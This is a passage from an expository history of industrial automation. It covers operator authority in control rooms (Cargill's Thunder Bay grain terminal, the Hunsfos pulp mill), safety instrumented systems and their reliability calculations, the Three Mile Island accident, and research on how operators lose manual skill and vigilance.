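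Managers could also use the same information to monitor operators. At another of the mills, a system let them track each operator's performance. Some expected this to make discipline fairer, because managers could no longer punish someone arbitrarily when there was a record of what had happened. Others feared constant surveillance. In her 1981 study of office workers, Zuboff had found that such monitoring could lead to false records. Bill collectors who could not keep up with their computer entered work they had not done, so their managers saw high productivity that did not match the money coming in.

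Zuboff thought that managers' distrust of workers could reinforce itself. Managers who do not trust workers' judgment give them less discretion, the workers stop trying, and the managers conclude that they were right. Her account is persuasive, but researchers have cited it far more often than they have tested it. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cited her book, and classed 153 of the citations as cursory. He found no quantitative study that directly tested her theory.

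### Two people in one control room

*Grain Terminal Automation* (Novek, 1988) examines a dispute over who should sit at the keyboard at a grain terminal in Thunder Bay, Ontario, owned by the American company Cargill. Workers there unloaded grain from railway cars, cleaned and stored it, and loaded it onto ships. The terminal's control room raised the same problem as those in process plants, although a grain terminal is not strictly a process plant.

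Before the modernization, a superintendent stood at a blackboard that listed the contents of every bin. He telephoned orders to workers around the building, who pulled levers to start the conveyors and positioned the spouts by hand. He positioned the spouts himself only when a ship was loading. Five managers were responsible for as many as 73 hourly workers, and night shifts often ran with no supervisor. The workers could therefore set the pace. People in the trade called it "killing the job" when workers slowed down, and grain companies wanted to stop it.

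From 1978 Cargill motorised the equipment and then connected it to a computer with three keyboards. Typing in a movement of grain now replaced both the superintendent's order and the worker's pulling of a lever. Managers and workers could each claim, with some justification, that using the keyboard was a new version of their old job.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly workers | About 60 | 60 |
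| Workers needed for a single shift | About 60 | 31 |
| Maintenance workers and technicians | 6 | 17 |
| Salaried staff | 5 | 13 |
| Grain handled in a year | 875,000 tonnes | 1.3 million tonnes |

The permanent workers kept their jobs because Cargill went from one shift a day to as many as three. Five men with a machine replaced about two dozen temporary workers, who had emptied boxcars by hand. Novek found nobody on either side who missed that heavy, dusty work.

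Cargill had planned to put two managers and no union members in the control room on each shift. The union feared that managers would then be able to run the terminal during a strike, and officials at the Canadian Grain Commission suspected that this was Cargill's aim. After a two-week strike in 1981, mainly about hours and overtime, the two sides agreed in August 1982 that the union would supply one control-room operator per shift. Cargill chose the operators for aptitude instead of seniority and trained them for six months. It took two years to fill the five posts.

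The result was a slightly odd division of work in the control room. The union's operator had two keyboards, one for receiving grain and one for cleaning and storing it. Beside him, a supervisor had a third keyboard, for loading ships, at a station called "the decision maker". Only the supervisor's screen showed shipping information. He could override the operator but rarely did, and the two usually talked things over as equals. One operator thought the supervisor did up to 90% of the same work he did.

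The technology did not require this arrangement. The supervisor got the job of loading ships because the old superintendent had positioned the spouts for them. The union asked for a second operator on each shift, but in January 1986 an arbitration board ruled for the company, finding that loading ships had never been exclusively the work of the union's members.

Novek concludes that automation blurred the old division between managers and workers without ending the conflict over it. He also thinks Cargill underestimated, in its original plan, how much the system needed experienced people. Grain arrives in different kinds, grades and states of cleanliness, so operators had to decide how to route, store and blend it. They could also manually override the automatic procedure when it did not fit.

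Novek's conclusion probably applies to more plants than he expected. He believed that refineries and chemical plants were different, because their materials flow continuously and operators seldom need to intervene. But the surveys of control loops found operators making hundreds of changes in a shift, with a large minority of loops in manual.

Management still got most of the control over the computer's rules. The operator's union had won him the job of working at the keyboard and a say in what he typed, and he decided where the grain should go. But some of the eight new salaried staff did programming and analysis.

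### The oil workers' strike of 1980

A 1980 strike by an American union, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, may have given other companies the idea that the Thunder Bay union feared. Farmer recalled in 2021 that the strike had been "a huge driving force for industrial automation". By his account, companies had already seen what automation could do, and the strike let them shift their attention from experienced workers to new equipment. Some broke production records or improved their product.

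The mechanism is plausible, because managers can more easily run a plant during a strike if it needs fewer people. But Farmer was an automation engineer who had called the union movement "a dinosaur" in 1978, and he was recalling events from four decades earlier. His one detailed example is a machine that stacked boxes on pallets, which is very different from a refinery's control loops.

A second source supports the timing but little else. In a later preface to *Forces of Production*, his history of automated machine tools, Noble recalls an "unprecedented rush toward computer-based automation" in the early 1980s. He regretted the rush and was on the other side of the argument from Farmer, so their agreement that a change happened is useful. However, Noble links it to a recession and the growing political strength of business, not to the oil strike.

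Sales figures can't show whether the strike led plants to adopt distributed control systems, because McMahon's series for these systems starts in 1981. Honeywell and Yokogawa had introduced theirs five years before the strike, and Farmer himself had predicted in 1978 that each operator would have to control more loops. The strike may well have sped up some projects, but there is no good evidence that it did more.

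### Giving operators more control at Hunsfos

From 1964 to 1967, the Hunsfos paper mill near Kristiansand, Norway, tried to increase its operators' control, with largely the same equipment. The employers' federation and the trade unions jointly sponsored the experiment. Engelstad, who supervised the work, describes it in *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control* (1969).

The researchers chose the department that made chemical pulp. Operators there boiled wood chips in acid to dissolve the lignin, which binds the fibres together. They then screened out knots and dirt, and bleached most of the pulp to remove the remaining lignin and its colour. Each man kept to his own job. One boilerman had discovered that a particular boiler was especially good for one kind of wood, and had kept this to himself.

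Information also flowed poorly. About an hour after screening of a new batch began, the laboratory made test sheets showing how clean the pulp was. The screener could have used them to correct the batch while it was still running, but the laboratory sent them to the foreman, who was often out of his office doing odd jobs around the department that the operators regarded as outside their duties. Because he did these jobs, the operators had even less reason to learn anything new.

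Engelstad's team worked with the mill's technologists to draw up a table they called a matrix of variances. It listed the ways in which wood, acid and pulp could vary, and showed where each variation arose, where someone could notice it and where someone could correct it. The aim was to have the same group notice and correct each variation.

The mill then began training operators to do every job in the department. It gave them their own repairman for small breakdowns, installed telephones, set up a place on the shop floor where everyone could see the measurements, and had each shift elect a representative. In January 1966 it also introduced a group bonus for the quality of the pulp. The old bonus had rewarded the number of batches, although the paper machines usually could not use pulp any faster.

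| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts between operators per shift | 26 (1965) | 44 (1967) |
| Suggestions from operators | About one a year (1958–64) | 53 at meetings in 1966 |
| Cleanliness of fir pulp, as a share of the maximum bonus | 42% (early 1966) | 60% (1967) |
| Tearing strength of fir pulp, on the same scale | 63% (early 1966) | 90% at its peak, then 71% (1967) |
| Chlorine used per ton of pulp | 87.3 | 73.5 |

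The average weekly bonus rose by 45% from the first half of 1966 to the second, and in 1967 it settled at 24% above its level in the first half of 1966. These figures probably overstate the improvement. The mill received unusually bad timber in early 1966, so some of the rise was a return to normal. Chemical costs were already falling before the experiment. The count of contacts came from interviews, and the meetings invited suggestions, so neither comparison is quite fair. There was no similar department to compare with, and nobody can separate the effect of the new jobs from that of the new bonus.

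When Engelstad presented the results, someone in the audience asked how he had avoided the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they are getting attention. He replied that he had done nothing to avoid it and would like to make it permanent.

The most convincing result is that two groups of operators changed how they worked together. Boiling and bleaching both remove lignin, so the less the boilermen remove, the more the bleachers have to. The boilermen had been cooking the pulp longer than the standard required, and the bleachers had been bleaching it less. During the experiment both groups reversed these practices, and the bleachers took on some of the boilermen's work. Engelstad could explain this only by supposing that the men had begun to aim for the best result for the whole department. In effect, they had adjusted their own targets. Operators elsewhere were losing that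 power to supervisory computers in the same decade.

That power had limits. In the summer of 1966, managers became more concerned about the cost of materials, but the operators carried on as before because nobody had turned the new concern into a goal they could use. Management still decided what the bonus rewarded, and so what the operators tried to achieve. In 1967, managers were busy with market problems and a rebuilding programme, and gave the experiment little attention. Progress stopped, and some operators told interviewers they were disappointed.

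The company pursued the idea further in 1968, when it had a team of operators run two paper machines without shift foremen, and productivity was satisfactory. By 1969 the company planned to end the old kind of shift supervision altogether, although five years earlier its policy had been to strengthen the foremen.

### Less skilled or more responsible?

These cases bear on an old argument among sociologists. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), Robert Blauner argued that automation would reverse the damage done by the assembly line. Workers in continuous-process plants would be responsible for a whole process instead of repeating one small task, and managers would consult them.

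Harry Braverman took the opposite view in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He thought that employers used machinery to separate planning work from doing it, so that managers held the knowledge and workers became less skilled and easier to control. Part of his evidence came from James Bright, who had studied automation in the 1950s. Bright welcomed the reduction in physical effort, but Braverman emphasized that workers also lost skill.

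Joan Woodward, who studied management, reached a conclusion closer to Braverman's. She and a colleague wrote in 1970 that as control became mechanised, operators "increasingly cease to be responsible for making the product". Novek notes that this kind of theory would predict the growth in Cargill's salaried staff, since managers would want to run such expensive equipment themselves.

The evidence on skill slightly favours Blauner. Cargill required its control-room operators to have a high-school education or the equivalent, and to learn about microprocessors as well as grain. At the pulp mills, judging pulp by hand became less valuable, but operators needed a difficult new skill, interpreting the screens. Even before the experiment, Hunsfos operators had more variety and personal control than most industrial workers. But few workers benefited. At Thunder Bay, only five of sixty hourly workers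 got the better job, and many of the most senior had neither the aptitude nor the desire for it.

Braverman's account fits the evidence better on authority. Cargill first tried to keep workers out of the control room, and Tiger Creek's managers took back the work that had made operators more useful. But he underestimated how often such plans fail. Cargill's union forced it to share the room, and Hunsfos's management chose to give operators more say because it wanted better pulp. Three companies are too few to show which outcome was usual, and two of them had strong unions and managers willing to let researchers in for long periods.

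A job could therefore become more skilled while the person doing it lost authority, a possibility neither Blauner nor Braverman allowed for. The union at Thunder Bay won access to a keyboard, and the workers at Tiger Creek had the cost data for a while, but as far as the accounts show, neither group gained the right to change the program.

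## Automatic shutdown systems that act without the operator

Managers at Tiger Creek and Thunder Bay wanted to keep authority for themselves. Engineers, by contrast, made emergency shutdowns automatic because a person may be too slow or may do the wrong thing in the seconds or minutes before an accident.

At Ardeer, the watcher decided when to drown the charge. In a modern plant, a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors, logic and valves stops the process when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers call this automatic stop a trip. The operator can usually still stop the plant earlier by pressing a button, but can no longer keep it running past the limit.

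### From relays to safety computers

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of Norwegian university lectures by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses the example of a storage tank that could overflow. An ordinary control loop sets the filling rate. If its valve opens when it shouldn't, the tank may overfill, so a second level sensor operates a separate shutdown valve through its own logic.

In an older plant, the logic would consist of relays. While the level is safe, current flows through a float switch and holds a relay closed. The relay powers a small electric valve that keeps compressed air on the shutdown valve, and the air pressure holds the shutdown valve open against a spring. When the liquid lifts the float to, say, 95% of the tank's height, the switch breaks the circuit, the air escapes and the spring shuts the valve. A cut wire or a loss of air has the same effect, so many faults stop the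 plant instead of leaving it unprotected.

Engineers call a rule like this an interlock. It normally latches, so even after the level falls, the valve stays shut until the operator presses a reset button. Without the latch, the tank would refill and the interlock would trip again. The reset works only when the level is back below the limit, so the operator chooses when to restart but cannot cancel the trip.

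Later systems run the same rules in software. *Industrial Process Control Systems* (Alford and Buckbee, 2020) describes the safety instrumented system (SIS) as a parallel control system with many separate trips, generally running on dedicated hardware or a specialised PLC. The computer can test itself for some faults, but a programming mistake can affect every trip at once. Hardwired systems are still in use, and *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) lists failure data for both hardwired and programmable systems.

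The shutdown system has to be separate from the ordinary controls because they may be what has failed. Suppose both used the same level sensor, and it stuck at 60% when the setpoint was 70%. The controller would keep filling the tank, and the shutdown system would never shut the valve because it would also receive a reading of 60%.

### The chance of failing when needed

A trip system may go years without having to act, so some of its faults are hard to notice. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for its inspectors, distinguishes safe failures, which may trip the plant for no reason, from dangerous ones, which may prevent a trip. If the float in a tank's high-level switch jams in its low position, nobody knows until the tank overfills or someone tests the switch.

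Write *λ* for the rate of dangerous undetected failures and *τ* for the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the sensor has failed is close to zero. After a time *t* it is about *λt*. The average over the whole interval is the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

PFD = (1/*τ*) ∫₀^*τ* *λt* d*t* = *λτ*/2

If a sensor has one such failure in 50 years and technicians test it every year, its PFD is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. It would be out of action without anyone knowing for an average of 3.65 days a year, and so would miss about one demand in a hundred.

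A plant can't check this figure by watching one sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with nearly the same failure rate would go through about 56 yearly tests before one found a fault. A site with 25 such components should find a fault roughly every second year.

Testing every six months would halve the PFD to 0.005, but some tests require a shutdown. Process Engineering's *Optimising the proof test burden* describes companies looking for ways to shorten shutdowns, which testing lengthens considerably. HSE's inspectors have also found test methods that could not reveal every fault, and some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, cannot be tested without destroying them. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the dangerous failures and the plant replaces the sensor only every ten years, the missed failures contribute 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.01 to the average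 PFD, which nearly doubles to 0.019.

### Voting and common causes

Plants can reduce the PFD by installing more sensors. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can trip the plant, so protection fails only if both have failed. The chance of that is about (*λt*)² at time *t*, which averages (*λτ*)²/3 over the interval. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, any two sensors can trip the plant. Protection fails if both sensors in any of the three pairs have failed, so the PFD is three times as large, or (*λτ*)².

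The table uses the same sensor as before. It also assumes that each sensor wrongly signals a trip once in 20 years and that technicians repair it within a week.

| Arrangement | PFD if failures are independent | PFD if 15% have a common cause | False trips if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | One in 20 years |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.0016 | One in 10 years |
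| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0018 | One in about 3,500 years |

One-out-of-two voting gives slightly better protection than two-out-of-three voting, but it causes twice as many false trips as a single sensor, because either sensor can cause one. Two-out-of-three voting almost eliminates false trips, so plants often pay for the third sensor.

The gain in protection depends heavily on independence. One technician may set all three sensors wrongly, or the same dirt may block them. Engineers write *β* for the fraction of failures that have a common cause. For two-out-of-three voting,

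PFD = [(1 − *β*)*λτ*]² + *βλτ*/2

With *β* at 15%, independent failures contribute about 0.0003 and common causes 0.0015. A second sensor therefore makes the system only about six times better, compared with 75 times if failures were independent. Adding more identical sensors would hardly help, because the common causes would still contribute 0.0015.

The 15% comes from field data. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended raising *β* from an earlier handbook's 6% to 15% for transmitters, and from 5% to 12% for shutdown valves, and warned that earlier predictions may have been too optimistic. The figures are rough because the researchers had to judge causes from maintenance descriptions and talks with staff, and because some installations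 had no common-cause failures in certain equipment while others had many.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic shutdown systems in the process industries, expresses their required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL). *Proof Testing* (Green, 2016) gives the reliability band for each level for systems that seldom have to act.

| Level | Average PFD | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
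|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole path from sensor to valve. When the parts' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) are small, they can be added. If a tank has three voting sensors with a combined PFD of 0.0018 and one shutdown valve with a PFD of 0.01, the total without the logic is 0.0118, which is only SIL 1. If the control loop would otherwise overfill the tank once in ten years, the trip reduces that to about once in 850 years.

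A second shutdown valve on the same pipe, with *β* at 12%, lowers the valves' PFD to 0.0013 and the total to 0.0031. The system reaches SIL 2, and the tank should overflow about once in 3,200 years. An engineer who ignored common causes would have calculated 0.0005 and claimed SIL 3.

Wood notes in *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* that meeting the standard requires robust design, verification and routine testing as well as a good calculation. He adds that there is very little guidance for the many trips that reduce risk by less than a factor of ten.

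### Thirty minutes to think

Designers also have to decide which emergencies they can leave to operators. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic protection against faults that develop within about 30 minutes. Its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) states that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts.

Suppose an alarm shows that a tank of cooling water is emptying, and a backup pump must be running within 50 minutes. The designers have to allow 30 minutes for the operators to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and plan a response. That leaves 20 minutes to start the pump. If starting it takes 25 minutes, the designers need to specify a bigger tank or a pump that starts automatically.

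ONR describes the half-hour figure as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests the same 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. European regulators count the time from when the fault occurs, while ONR counts it from when the operator receives the indication.

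A plant can argue for less time where the task is simple, as in ONR's example of a crane driver who is already watching the load and only has to stop. The rule limits what designers may count on, but operators may act sooner. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to turn it off while it is working correctly and a protection signal still requires it.

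### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, operators turned down an emergency cooling system less than five minutes into an accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what they did and what their instruments showed.

The reactor heated water that was under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This water flowed through steam generators, where its heat turned a separate supply of water into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, maintained the pressure.

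Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds. The reactor's water grew hotter and its pressure rose, which opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the reactor and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay continued to produce about 6% of the previous heat, so the fuel still needed cooling.

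The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel indicated that the power used to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two high-pressure pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

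He did this because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Operators had learned to keep it within a certain range and never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water. Pressure in a solid system is hard to control, and the system may be damaged. Frederick told the Commission that he had thought the injection was excessive. Soon steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer, so its level kept rising while the reactor was losing water. The operators began draining off still more.

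The instruments gave some clues. The pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant, which the Commission thought should have clearly alerted the operators to a leak. But no display showed directly that the water was boiling. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F, and one emergency procedure listed 200 °F as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted this because a valve had been leaking for some time and the pipe was often near 200 °F. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operator Craig Faust later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

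The accident severely damaged the reactor. The Commission put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. But it expected a negligible effect on people's physical health, because the plant contained most of the radiation.

### Locking operators out or telling them more

The Three Mile Island accident is good evidence that operators should not be able to override protection systems. The President's Commission found that emergency water injection would have prevented core damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had left it running, so a simple lock to keep them from turning down the pumps would probably have saved the reactor.

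The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first drew this lesson, and eight days after the accident it told plants in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety systems. Sixteen days later, *IE Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception to take account of the strength of the reactor vessel. A fuller version, in *Bulletin 79-06A*, allows operators to override a safety system if leaving it on would make the plant unsafe, and gives the example of injection that threatens the vessel. The operators' fear of too much water was therefore reasonable in general, though badly wrong that morning.

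Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bring Buttons Back* that the interface at Three Mile Island hid the reactor's true state and that the plant's design "sidelined human control". They are right about the interface, which left operators without the information to judge what the automatic protection was doing. The claim about control is harder to accept, because the operators had enough control to turn down the emergency cooling, and did so. An NRC official told the President's Commission that designers had assumed the operator was "a force for good" who could only improve matters.

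The Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the control room's design as well as operator error, which it did not treat as the fundamental cause. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, warned that operators at another plant had mistakenly turned off the same kind of cooling. He urged the company to send clear instructions, but it sent none.

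Another failure that morning shows why operators need some power to intervene. Three emergency pumps had started automatically to supply the steam generators, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines blocked the water. Two lights showed that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. After eight minutes Faust found the closed valves and opened them. Staff may have left both shut after a test two days earlier, in which case the test was a common cause that disabled both lines. The delay made little difference to the outcome, but it took a person to get the water through.

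Locking operators out would have prevented this accident, but it is a poor general rule unless designers can foresee every case in which the automatic action is wrong. ONR's compromise is better. It always lets operators add protection and bars them only from cancelling a "correct" action. Someone must still decide whether an action is correct. An operator who has to decide needs instruments that show the valve's actual position and whether the water is boiling. Better displays would have cost little. The President's Commission thought a few fairly inexpensive changes to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage.

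### False trips and bypasses

Unnecessary trips can make operators less likely to trust a safety system. Reviews of reports from 1969 to 1980, summarised by the NRC, found a high rate of unneeded safety injections, particularly at plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Operators at the Babcock & Wilcox plants had contributed by routinely starting the injection pumps by hand after a reactor shutdown to restore the pressurizer level. Operators used to raising the level with emergency pumps may have found it natural to turn the pumps down when the level looked too high.

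A false trip stops production and may spoil material in the vessels. A plant with 50 single-sensor trips, each with one false trip in 20 years, will have two or three unnecessary shutdowns a year, or five with one-out-of-two voting. Lundteigen (2007), in *PDS method*, describes a Norwegian method that calculates this lost production alongside the chance of failing to trip. Sudden shutdowns can also be dangerous. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, companies running hazardous sites have to show they have considered whether their safety systems could start an accident.

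Plants use bypasses to temporarily prevent a sensor from tripping the plant. A technician needs one to calibrate a level sensor without shutting the inlet valve. A low-flow trip may need one during start-up, when the flow begins at zero. During a bypass, the operator normally still receives the reading and any alarm, but the valve stays open.

A forgotten bypass can greatly increase a shutdown system's probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the tank's single sensor stays bypassed for 30 days in a year, the bypass adds 30/365, or about 0.08, to its PFD of 0.01. Lundteigen and Rausand compare two ways of spending a month repairing a one-out-of-two system while the plant keeps running. If technicians disconnect both sensors, the time without protection contributes 57 times as much to the PFD as hidden failures do. If they disconnect only the failed sensor and leave the other working, the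 repair contributes only slightly more than hidden failures do.

Plants therefore normally require a supervisor's permission for a bypass, and often a key. The consultancy Kenexis, explaining IEC 61511, says that every bypass needs a time limit and other measures to make up for the lost protection. Often an operator provides the substitute protection by watching the level on another instrument and shutting the valve by hand if the level gets too high. Automation Forum's *IEC 61511 Safety Bypass and Override* treats a permanent bypass as a change to the plant's design, which needs a new safety analysis.

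## Alarms, monitoring and taking over by hand

By the early 1980s, the operator's whole job in highly automated plants was to watch the controls and take over if they failed. An operator standing in for a bypassed trip does the same on a smaller scale. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are badly suited to this work and that automation makes them worse at it.

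Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and she thought their errors could be a major source of trouble, though she had no figures because people who collected them were reluctant to publish. A designer can also automate only what he knows how to specify, so the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In a plant that runs and shuts down automatically, the operator may still have to handle start-ups and unforeseen faults, which are among the hardest tasks.

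### Losing the feel for a valve

Bainbridge next argues that manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An operator who has spent months watching a screen may have only a beginner's skill when he takes over, and may make the process oscillate. He then can't easily tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the oscillation. He usually takes over after something has gone wrong, when he needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual but is unlikely to be either.

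She based this on studies of step changes, in which someone moves a reading from one steady value to another. Edwards and Lees had collected such studies in *The Human Operator in Process Control* (1974), and Umbers reviews several of them in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems* (1976). In one, Kragt and Landeweerd asked people to control the temperature of an air mixer. At first they followed the temperature closely, overshot the target and then undershot it. Later they closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again and made one slight correction. Crossman and Cooke had seen similar behaviour with a heated water bath.

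Delay is what makes the task hard. Attwood (1969), in *The interaction between human and automatic control*, studied operators at British paper mills who set the weight of the paper by adjusting a valve on the flow of pulp. After a typical adjustment the weight does not change for about three minutes, and then it approaches its new value gradually. The share of the change that has appeared after *t* minutes is

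1 − e^(−(*t* − 3)/20)

If an operator made exactly the right adjustment and weighed a sample twenty minutes later, he would see only 57% of the change he wanted. He might well conclude that he had moved the valve too little, and move it again.

Attwood recorded a night when this happened. The order called for the paper's weight to drop from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds on the trade's scale from 22:20. The new shift came on at 22:00, and five minutes later its operator closed the valve considerably. A sample at 22:20 weighed 22.6, so he closed it further. At 22:50 the paper was exactly right and he left the valve alone. The next sample was too light, at 20.2, so he opened the valve in two steps. The sample after that was too heavy, at 22.1. The valve swung back and forth until four in the morning and ended up exactly where he had first put it.

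This case does not quite fit Bainbridge's summary of the research, that experienced operators make few moves and reach the new level smoothly. Nothing on the machine was automatic, and when Attwood presented the paper he said that such an operator would have controlled the weight hundreds if not thousands of times, yet he still spent six hours hunting. The operator on the previous shift had left the valve untouched for three hours although the sheet was slightly heavy, and someone in Attwood's audience suggested that he had learned not to trust the samples.

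Attwood's laboratory experiments suggest that poor manual control was due as much to the operator's information as to his skill. Tap water ran through an electric kettle and 18 feet of copper pipe into a stirred vessel. Subjects had to raise the vessel's temperature, for example from 40 to 55 °C, by adjusting the power, with only a thermometer to guide them. One fairly good subject never got the temperature under control on the first attempt and took 70 minutes on the second. Attwood then let a new group adjust the power only once every five minutes, and most of them succeeded the first time. Another group, given a chart of recent temperatures instead of the thermometer, did best on a first attempt, and many of them moved the power to the right setting and waited. Attwood shows typical subjects and gives no averages, but the differences he describes are large.

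These experiments followed people as they learned a skill, but none measured anyone losing one, so Bainbridge had to infer the loss. The closest thing to an observation of it came from N. K. Bridge, who was in Attwood's audience. Bridge had known an operator who made very few changes to the valve until he saw a computer control it. Afterwards, on the few occasions when he had control himself, he made more changes and larger ones. This is only one case, and the operator may have been copying the computer. Attwood replied that his company had programmed its computer so that an operator who took over could make only very small changes.

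Later researchers measured this loss in other occupations. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation removed. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are like pilots, Bainbridge was right to worry about their cognitive skills but worried too much about their manual ones.

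The most recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspected adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, on the screen during examinations. In the three months before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The fall of six percentage points is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

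The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, and it covered only 19 doctors, all experienced. It also can't distinguish lost skill from lowered attention. A doctor used to an automatic marker may look less carefully when it is off, and might recover within a few weeks. Either way, a decline within three months is much faster than most people would have expected.

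### Knowing what the plant is doing

Taking over also requires knowledge, and Bainbridge distinguished knowledge of how the plant behaves in general from knowledge of what it is doing now. Operators learn how the plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and they recall this easily only if they use it often. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience, and worried that early automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

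The experiments that Umbers reviews partly support her. People who were given a scientific explanation of the air mixer did no better than those who weren't, and in the water bath experiment they did markedly worse. But Attwood found that papermakers improved when he showed them his laboratory model and explained the delays. Umbers suggests that training helps if it covers the key features of a process, such as how it responds to a change.

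Bainbridge had done her own research on the second kind of knowledge. In *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974), experienced operators and university students thought aloud while running a simulation of a job that involved sharing out electricity among five steel furnaces. The electricity board limited how much the works could use in each half hour and charged severe penalties for exceeding the limit.

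The operators changed the power only nine or ten times an hour. In between, an experienced operator reviewed the furnaces one by one, noting what stage each had reached, what came next and how that would affect total consumption. When consumption was too high he often did nothing, because he knew that a furnace would soon finish a stage and stop drawing power. Beginners cut the power straight away and only slowly learned to look ahead. The experienced operator often worked from this mental picture without rereading the instruments, but it could mislead him. If another furnace changed stage after he had made a plan, he might carry out the plan although it was no longer needed.

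Someone who has only been watching automatic controls does not have a clear picture of what the process is doing, and building one takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act within two minutes of a failure must do so with very little information.

The steelworks study is good evidence that the mental picture exists, but weaker evidence that it improves results. Bainbridge found that the operators and the students controlled the power about equally well. She also acknowledged that people thinking aloud may leave things out or describe their thoughts inaccurately.

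### Watching a quiet display

Bainbridge thought the operator's job was no easier if it was only to watch the automatic system and call for help. She cited the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, whom the Royal Air Force had asked to find out why people watching radar screens missed targets. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report when it occasionally jumped a double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

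*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50% within two hours. Bainbridge's conclusion that it is "humanly impossible" for operators to watch for unlikely abnormalities is stronger than the evidence supports, since people were still detecting at least half the signals at the end of the watch.

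Mackworth's volunteers had about thirty signals an hour to find, whereas a controller in a plant may fail only once in several months. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the share of targets among the images they showed from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people detected a larger proportion of them but also reported more that weren't there. An operator waiting for a very rare fault would therefore probably do worse than Mackworth's volunteers, though no laboratory can run an experiment long enough to match the job.

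Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. One possibility is that people become less able to tell a signal from its background. Another is that they see as well as before but demand more certainty before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates these by counting false reports as well as correct ones. The measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-report rate)

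where *z* converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. Suppose someone starts by catching 85% of signals and wrongly reporting 5% of the other moments, so that *d′* = 1.04 + 1.64 = 2.68. An hour later he catches only 75%. If he still makes false reports 5% of the time, *d′* has dropped to 2.32 and he really is seeing less well. If his false reports have fallen to 2.3%, *d′* is 2.67, almost the same as before, and he has only become more cautious.

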